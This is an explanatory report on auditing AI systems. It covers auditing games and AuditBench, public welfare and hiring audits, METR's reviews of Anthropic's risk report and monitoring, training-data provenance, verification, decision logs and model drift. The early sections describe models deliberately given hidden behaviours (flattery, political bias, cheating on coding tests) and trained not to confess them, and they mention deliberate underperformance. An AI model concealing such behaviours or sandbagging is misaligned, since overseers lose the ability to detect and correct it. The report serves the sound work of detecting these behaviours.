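The successful teams' techniques included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The training data contained the invented documents, so a team that found them could read most of the answer in plain English.

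This result fits the case for more access, but the experiment was small. If access made no difference and only one of the four teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team limited to queries. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger successor, *AuditBench*, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted the behaviours by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded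 if any was right.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for plain text, which the target continues | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

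The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and trained not to confess by the weaker of the two methods. With the stronger method, the agent did slightly worse using white-box tools than using ordinary chat. The gains from black-box tools also largely disappeared on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and by the stronger method.

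The agent was part of the problem. When one model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the internal tools turned up features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same tools.

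This does not show that queries are as good as full access. The successful black-box tools let the auditor dictate how an answer starts or remove the chat format, and an ordinary chat window allows neither. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 study in which human teams with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. More importantly, none of the agent's tools let it read the training data. Together, the two experiments suggest that the data may have been more useful than the weights in the original one, though nobody seems to have tested the two separately in a controlled comparison.

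### Rotterdam's welfare model

The best evidence about statistical systems that governments already use on people comes from cases where someone obtained the files. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by estimated risk of fraud, and those with the highest scores could be investigated. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published their findings in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

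The model combined hundreds of decision trees and used 315 inputs. The city had fitted it to 12,707 past investigations. The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could change one characteristic of a person at a time and recalculate the score as often as they liked, and the city could not alter the results. They found that being a woman, being a parent, being young and not speaking Dutch well could all raise a person's score.

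In principle, an outsider with unlimited queries could have found these effects too. The code and data also revealed how the inputs were produced, which would have been much harder to discover from outside. Some inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgements, for example of a person's appearance. Where caseworkers had written comments, the city's software could record only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism counted the same. An auditor who had only the final numbers would have no reason to suspect this.

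A model and its training data also do not record what investigators did once they had the ranking, or how they treated the people at the top of it.

### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, look for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and put together a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

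Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of 0.93 and was not a statistically significant difference. The records of earlier stages were less reassuring:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Minimum salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
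| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall outcomes would have found the system fair, but this is true only of an audit that looked at hiring alone. Her figures for 2017 show a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between men's and women's shortlisting rates, with roughly 18% of all candidates shortlisted. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, those figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.69, so even a crude comparison of shortlisting rates would have flagged a possible problem. Access to records of every stage helped here mainly by letting the auditor see which stage to measure.

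By 2022 the gap had shrunk to about 1.3 points. The overall shortlisting rate had also halved, to about 9%, which alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points if women's relative disadvantage had stayed the same. The rest of the narrowing may reflect a real improvement or a change in the mix of candidates and vacancies.

Barcelona Activa cooperated with the auditor, but neither had access to the ranking method of the agency's supplier, TalentClue, or to the results of any fairness tests TalentClue had run. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody had recorded when they did so, which search terms they chose or whom the search had left out. The auditor therefore could not say how much of the disparity came from the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates. The data also contained no information on skills or experience, and 24% of the records lacked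 the candidate's gender.

People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or somebody may have removed them while preparing the dataset. More access to existing files might not help, because the relevant records may never have existed.

### What Anthropic's outside reviewers saw

Developers of the most capable AI models have recently started to let some outsiders see much more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some material removed, assesses, among other things, whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. It also describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company.

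METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version of this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

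The extra access did not overturn the main conclusion, but it weakened one of the reasons for believing it. This matters because the monitoring would become more important with more capable models. A reader of the public version could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and still trusted its safeguards too much.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a document that Anthropic had written and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's check.

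About two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on far more access. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

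The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much of this a company can keep from everyone else. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts, who might have read it differently, cannot examine it.

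### What fuller access costs

Any provider could give Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Cen and Alur say the training procedure, the steps by which a company makes its model, is perhaps the most valuable information about a commercial product. Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone with enough queries can in theory reconstruct a model. Cen and Alur suggest that a cap on the number of queries may be appropriate.

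Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the danger of leaks. A provider can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface without letting them copy the weights. Such an interface is difficult to design because auditors could work out the weights from some combinations of internal values. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already reduce similar risks in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

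Privacy is a separate problem. A hiring tool's training files contain applicants' CVs, and an audit for bias may also need data on their ethnicity or health. One option is to give auditors a mock model and invented data so they can write tests, which the provider then runs on the real model and data. Amsterdam's staff did something similar when they ran journalists' tests and returned only totals. This keeps the applicants' files private, but the auditor again has to trust the organisation under audit to run the tests properly.

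Auditors also need time and help to use what they receive. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he fears that auditors who work at a company every day will make friends there and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

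Most of this access depends on the provider's goodwill. A company that opens its files risks embarrassment and perhaps legal liability, and it can refuse the next request if it dislikes the last report. The companies with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to volunteer access. A customer has some leverage before it signs a contract, and Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies use it to require access to documentation, operational data and test results.

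## Tracing the data a system was trained on

The auditor of Barcelona's employment agency could not tell whether people aged 55 and over were missing from the dataset because the agency had failed to reach them or because someone had removed them. A record of each change made to the data between the agency's database and the auditor's file would have shown which had happened.

Provenance is the recorded origin of a dataset and the changes made to it. For a hiring tool fitted to 10,000 old applications, a good record would contain at least the following:

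| Entry | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One employer's recruitment files | Whether the tool now ranks people for similar jobs |
| Collection date | 2015 to 2024 | Whether the files reflect outdated hiring practices |
| People covered | 9,000 from group A, 1,000 from group B | Whether a group is rare or absent |
| Labels | 1 if the employer hired the person, 0 if not | What the tool is really learning to predict |
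| Filtering | CVs with a gap of over a year removed as "incomplete" | Whether cleaning removed one group more than another |
| Licence or permission | Applicants agreed to the use of their CVs for recruitment | Whether the provider may use the files for training |

The record also needs counts from before and after each filtering step. Suppose there are 9,000 CVs from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the rule for removing "incomplete" CVs removes 4% of group A's and 20% of group B's. That leaves 8,640 and 800, so group B's share drops from 10% to 8.5%. Someone who saw only the final counts would not know that the provider's cleaning had caused the drop.

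### Datasheets and missing licences

The practice of documenting datasets in a standard form largely goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first circulated in 2018 and published in its final version in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use. To fill in a datasheet, dataset creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues wanted the questions to make creators think about their choices, so a datasheet that a provider fills in after training loses much of its value.

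Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that people often build datasets by trial and error, then document the process as if it had been orderly, which hides the decisions that others might have disputed.

Early surveys found that even basic facts about datasets were often missing. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, examined more than 1,800 public text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted over 70% of licences and had licence error rates above 50%. The correct licence was often stricter than the one listed on the site. By tracing datasets back to their creators, the group reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%.

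*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content across all of them carried restrictions on commercial use. A provider could therefore copy a dataset's licence correctly into its records and still be wrong about what it may do with the contents. The study covered public datasets, so it gives little idea of how well employers document their own files.

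### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act, which will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, this must cover the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. Providers must also examine the data for likely biases, take measures against them and identify gaps in the data.

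Providers also have to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This could be the most useful requirement for hiring. A provider that treats past hiring decisions as a measure of merit, for example, would have to write that down, and a regulator could then challenge the assumption.

The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible" and says that datasets must be free of errors, a standard that no collection of old hiring decisions could meet.

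Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include "datasheets" describing the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but these articles give applicants no right to see it. Since providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, the file may go unread outside the company unless an authority asks for it.

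### Public summaries for general-purpose models

A provider that builds its hiring tool on another company's large language model usually has no record of the data used to train that model. Article 53 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

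The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a form for summarising their training data. The first part identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers the sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. The third describes how the provider handled copyright holders' objections to text and data mining and removed illegal content. Providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. This generally means the top 10% of scraped domains, with a lower requirement for small companies.

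The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. An employer might learn from it that a model's makers scraped a particular careers website, but not whether the model marks down applicants with career gaps.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that did not claim to be the required summary.

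They scored these five documents on up to 242 questions, giving full, half or no marks for each and more weight to the important ones. The four labelled summaries scored between 82% and 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's document scored 33%. Microsoft answered one question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

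The scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether the underlying data are good or the answers true. Bria AI scored highly partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. The totals also need some caution, because averaging the section scores, the paper's stated method, gives different figures. It also ranks the Polish model Bielik above Hugging Face's SmolLM3 for usefulness, reversing the paper's order. Microsoft's document comes last either way.

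Compliance was still patchy when the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests to 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker connected to the January study, lists 46 models without summaries in a preliminary count.

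### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released since 2022 that are publicly available to Californians, and it applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's twelve topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, size, licensing, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and any synthetic data.

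The law covers only generative AI, as Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) emphasises, so it does not apply to a scoring formula fitted to an employer's files. It might cover a hiring tool built on a language model, but it is unclear whether software sold only to employers counts as publicly available.

California's AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own and has no exemption for trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*). Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

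The first disclosures were vague. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Orr points out that such statements do not let anyone compare how the data might affect different populations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which compares these laws to nutrition labels, also finds the disclosures too vague to serve the lawmakers' purposes.

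xAI is challenging California's training data disclosure law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge declined to block enforcement while the case continues. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but thought it had not shown that this was likely. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that ruling on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in effect. California argues that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from. That is hard to accept when a summary lists little more than "public internet data", though the state could still demand more detail.

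### From "the data are documented" to "the data are not biased"

Suppose the hiring tool's provider has documented everything. The record shows that 1,000 people in the files had a career gap, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. If group B makes up a fifth of applicants with career gaps in the local labour market, a reader can see that the files underrepresent it. The reader can make this comparison only if someone recorded the groups and there is a suitable population to compare them with.

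If group B really makes up only 5% of the employer's applicants with career gaps, the files are representative, but 50 people are too few for reliable predictions about the group.

Labels are a more serious problem, because an accurate record of them doesn't show whether they are correct. Suppose the record accurately reports that managers rated 54% of group A and 42% of group B "good". The groups may have done equally well, with managers overlooking more of the strong workers in group B, or the managers may have rated everyone correctly.

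The source, dates, counts and labelling procedure can be identical in both cases, so describing them in more detail will not show which one is true. The provider would need separate evidence. It could ask assessors who do not know each worker's group to judge samples of work, then check how managers had rated the workers the assessors judged strong. If managers had rated 90% of 200 strong workers in group A "good" and 70% of 200 in group B, the 20-point difference would be easy to detect, because its standard error would be about 4 percentage points. But this only helps if the assessors are less biased than the managers.

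The record may also be incomplete or false. In a copyright case, Meta identified nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were only nine, according to *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* (Law360). The list alone could not establish what, if anything, was missing.

### LAION-5B: checking the data itself

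Outsiders can sometimes examine the data directly instead of relying on the record. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. He used safety scores that came with the dataset to narrow the search, then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching mainly finds images that authorities already know about.

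LAION-5B's makers had explained that its links came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and how they had filtered them. That description did not reveal the abuse images, and a small random sample would almost certainly have missed them too. With one suspected case per 1.8 million entries, a sample of 3,000 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any. To find them, Thiel needed the full list and a method designed to detect such images.

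LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. The new version did not change models already trained on the old one. Publishing the list also created a risk, since anyone who downloaded the images could have obtained illegal material. Developers who keep their datasets private avoid that risk, but outsiders cannot check those datasets for illegal material.

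### Proving which data a provider used

A provider that gives an auditor a set of files still has to show that the model was trained on them. Testing the model's answers is seldom enough. Models are often more confident about text they have seen, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can properly measure how often tests of this kind give false positives. Measuring this would require the same model trained without the text in question.

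An auditor can just refit the simple hiring formula. Under ordinary conditions the fitting program has a single best solution, so the same files should give the same weights, apart from rounding. Matching weights show that the files could have produced the tool, though other files could have too. For example, a dataset containing every CV twice would give the same weights.

Repeating the whole training of a large model would cost too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a cheaper procedure in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In outline:

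1. Before training, the provider commits to a random seed, which fixes the order in which the model will see the data.
2. During training, it regularly saves the model's weights, and it commits to the data and the saved weights by depositing digital fingerprints of them.
3. The auditor picks some intervals between saved versions, repeats the training for those, and checks whether the results match.

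Models tend to do unusually well on data they have just seen, and the auditor can use this as a further check without repeating any training.

The procedure is better at catching large deceptions than small ones. Suppose there are 100 intervals and the auditor repeats five at random. If the provider used undeclared data in 30 of them, the auditor has an 84% chance of picking at least one of those 30. If the provider did so in only one, the chance is 5%. Computers also do not reproduce large training runs exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, which could hide a small amount of extra data.

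In this procedure, the auditor has to see the training data. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that by showing that a model was trained on a fingerprinted dataset without revealing the model or the data. Garg and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 for logistic regression, the type of formula in the simple hiring tool, with about 250,000 records. This is much harder for neural networks. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

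None of these methods can detect files that the provider altered before it took the fingerprint. They also cover only the training that the provider carried out. A company that adapts someone else's language model can prove which CVs it added, but not what the original model was trained on.

### Attributing an output to particular data

A rejected applicant might want to know which files in the training data led to the rejection. A file's effect is usually defined as the change in the model's output when engineers remove that file and retrain the model.

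In the example of the 1,000 people with career gaps, 315 did well in the job, so the tool's estimate is 31.5%. If the engineers remove one successful person's file, the estimate falls by 0.07 percentage points to 314 / 999, or 31.43%. If they remove the files of all 50 people in group B, it falls to 285 / 950, or 30%. No single file accounts for much of the estimate. Removing files one at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two copies of a document is enough to produce an output, removing only one doesn't change the output.

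Refitting a large model for every file is impossible, so researchers use approximations. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, an older statistical technique, to machine learning. With *n* files, the change in a score from removing one of them is approximately

(1/*n*) × *s* · *H*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the gradient of the removed file's penalty with respect to the weights, *s* is the gradient of the applicant's score, and *H* measures how sharply the average penalty curves as the weights change. In the career-gap example, the formula gives −0.685 / 1,000, the same 0.07-point drop as refitting.

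The approximation suits simple formulas, but neural networks violate its assumptions. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom noted in *MAGIC* (2025) that existing methods' estimates for large models often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method comes much closer, but it requires replaying the training run, which an outside auditor can rarely do.

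OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words and word fragments of open training data for passages that exactly match parts of a model's answer, and returns them within seconds. A match proves that the passage was in the data, but not that it caused the answer. This kind of search doesn't work for a hiring tool that produces only a score, because there is no text to match.

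## Tracing versions and decisions: identifiers, logs and records

Good records of the training data are little help to an applicant who wants to know what happened to her own application. Suppose version 3.2 of the hiring tool ranked her 212th on 4 March, and she did not get an interview. To reconstruct the decision, the employer needs at least six records:

| Record | Example | What nobody can establish without it |
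|---|---|---|
| Input | Her CV, and the numbers the software extracted from it | Whether the software misread the CV |
| Model version | 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the weights | Which tests and audits apply to this decision |
| Settings | The "sales" profile, and any instructions to a language model | Whether the employer used the right profile |
| Score | 0.47 | How close she came |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Whether the score led to the rejection |
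| Human action | A named recruiter confirmed the rejection at 10:14 | Whether a person considered her application |

The employer needs both the CV and the numbers the software extracted from it. Suppose the applicant spent one year out of work and the software read it as two. If each year out of work has a weight of −0.8, correcting the mistake raises her score from 0.47 to 0.66, well above the threshold. Somebody has to compare the two records to find the mistake.

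Investigators can misidentify why outcomes changed if the records omit the decision threshold. If an employer raised its interview threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 on 1 March, an applicant who scored between the two would have got an interview in February but not in March. Someone who saw only the scores and outcomes might wrongly conclude that the provider had changed the model.

Records of human actions matter because employers often say that a person makes the final decision. A log might show that one recruiter confirmed 400 rejections in 20 minutes, an average of three seconds each. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention.

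Someone also decided to install version 3.2 and raise the threshold. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes linking technical records to approvals and waivers, so an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it.

### What happened, why, and whether it was justified

With all six records, the employer can say that the tool gave this CV a score of 0.47, that the threshold was 0.50, and that a recruiter confirmed the rejection.

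Why the tool gave her 0.47 is a harder question. The saved inputs and weights answer it for a simple formula, but not for a large language model, however complete the log. (What the employer should tell the applicant is a further problem.)

Whether the rejection was justified depends on facts outside the log, such as whether a career gap predicts sales performance and whether the law allows the employer to consider it. Logs can still contribute evidence, because an auditor with thousands of entries can compare selection rates across groups if the employer knows which groups the applicants belong to.

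### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring tools, so providers must work out whether its general purposes for logging require them to record the score or the threshold.

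Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets this duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets it out for deployers. Six months may be too short for hiring. An applicant who learns a year later that the hiring tool rejected most women may find that the employer has deleted her log entry, though she could argue that the system's purpose called for a longer period.

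The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council postponed these three articles but did not change their wording.

Standards may eventually supply the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard from May, covers how to choose events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events may indicate a substantial modification. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes the draft as the counterpart of an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and notes that neither was final in June.

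The Act separately requires human oversight, which means a competent person must be able to understand the system's output and overrule it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that keeping logs does not by itself satisfy this requirement.

### Making later changes visible

An employer facing a complaint might be tempted to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and in a chain, the program calculates each new hash from the previous hash and the new record:

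*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is the hash function. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses a simpler one that multiplies the previous hash by 43, adds the new record, divides the sum by 991 and keeps the remainder. Each record is written as a number made up of the applicant's rank followed by the digits after the score's decimal point, so rank 212 and score 0.47 become 21247. For the first record, the previous hash is 0.

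| Entry | Rank and score | Calculation before dividing | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211, 0.48 | 43 × 0 + 21148 = 21148 | 337 |
| 2 | 212, 0.47 | 43 × 337 + 21247 = 35738 | 62 |
| 3 | 213, 0.46 | 43 × 62 + 21346 = 24012 | 228 |

Suppose someone later lowers the score in entry 2 to 0.27, so that the rejection looks less close. Recalculating that entry gives 42, which does not match the stored 62. If the forger replaces the 62 as well, entry 3 gives 359 instead of 228. (A forger could beat the toy function by finding another record with the same remainder. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

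The forger can also recalculate every later hash, which makes the whole log consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 228, can then detect the change. Removing entries from the end is just as hard to detect, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The last hash therefore has to be stored where the employer cannot alter it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes software for AI agents that keeps the chain's length and last hash in a separate file. But the file is on the same computer as the log, so anyone who controls the computer could change both. *Mandato* (2026) describes another design for AI agents, which seals the log at intervals with timestamps from an outside service. More simply, an employer could email the latest hash to its auditor every evening.

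A tamper-evident log does not show that its entries were true. If a tool gave an applicant a score of 0.57 and faulty software recorded 0.47, the log preserves the 0.47. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach say an untrusted log keeper should have to prove that recorded events are still there and that today's log is consistent with earlier views of it. In their slides, they limit the guarantee to events logged before the keeper turned dishonest, and note that nobody knows when that happens.

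The log may also have been incomplete from the start. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting its operator, but this can only apply to entries that reached the log. If the software never recorded an application, the chain has no gap, and an auditor would need an independent count to notice the omission. For example, if the website sent 1,000 applicants a confirmation email and the log has 990 entries, ten are missing.

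### Running the decision again

An investigator who has the input, version and settings can also rerun the decision. A simple formula should give 0.47 every time. A match supports the log but does not prove that the employer used that version on 4 March, because another version might give the same score. A different result means a record is wrong or missing.

Large language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so two runs on the same input can give different answers. If a model answers "yes" to an applicant with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 2% when *p* is 0.99 and 48% when *p* is 0.6.

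Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely word, a setting called temperature zero, but reruns may still differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

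The order of calculations can depend on other people's requests. Providers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its calculations. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a common reason why identical requests get different answers. An employer can't log which other requests were in the batch, and the provider probably doesn't either.

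*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much such effects change a model's word probabilities. The changes were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A tool that relies on these probabilities would therefore be least repeatable for borderline applicants, for whom a small change also matters most.

Hardware and software updates also cause differences between reruns. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often cannot control which hardware runs their request. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) states that engineers can make reruns bit-for-bit identical, but with some drawbacks.

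With a large model, a mismatch between the recorded score and the score from a rerun is weak evidence of tampering. An investigator can learn more by repeating the decision many times. If 100 reruns give scores between 0.44 and 0.50, a recorded score of 0.47 is plausible, but 0.27 is suspicious.

All this works only if the old system still exists. A hiring tool may combine one company's CV reader, another's language model and the provider's own ranking formula, with a threshold set by the employer. By October, any of these companies may have updated its part, and the language model's supplier may have withdrawn it.

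### When an audit result expires

The same changes can make an audit out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of a commercial language model remains accurate. Facchini gave models a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name varied to suggest different genders or origins, and the university was either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious. Facchini tested each of the 216 profiles 25 times on each model.

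Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total. Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The providers had retired two of the others, and the hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service used for the audit.

GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but their average advantage fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts invested. An advantage for French names over White American ones, which was 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared. The requests were identical in both years, so the change did not come from their wording.

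The evidence for a change in GPT-4.1 is moderate. A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two years (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect had clearly changed once the analysis allowed for differences between the 36 names and for the number of tests. Facchini also ran each audit only once per date, so the study cannot show how much a model normally varies. GPT-4.1's elite advantage barely changed between September and October 2026, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation. But the same advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over those five weeks, and nobody outside Anthropic can determine why.

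Replacing a model can shift bias to an outcome that the old audit did not measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more than the others it funded. With its 2026 successor, the gap in funding decisions rose to 33 points while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

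Customers may get little warning before a model changes. In public documents from six companies, Facchini found promised notice periods ranging from none to six months, and no contract that guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for a model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal compliance, but the company gave no reason in this case. Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to a newer one on 8 October 2026, and announced this in a changelog.

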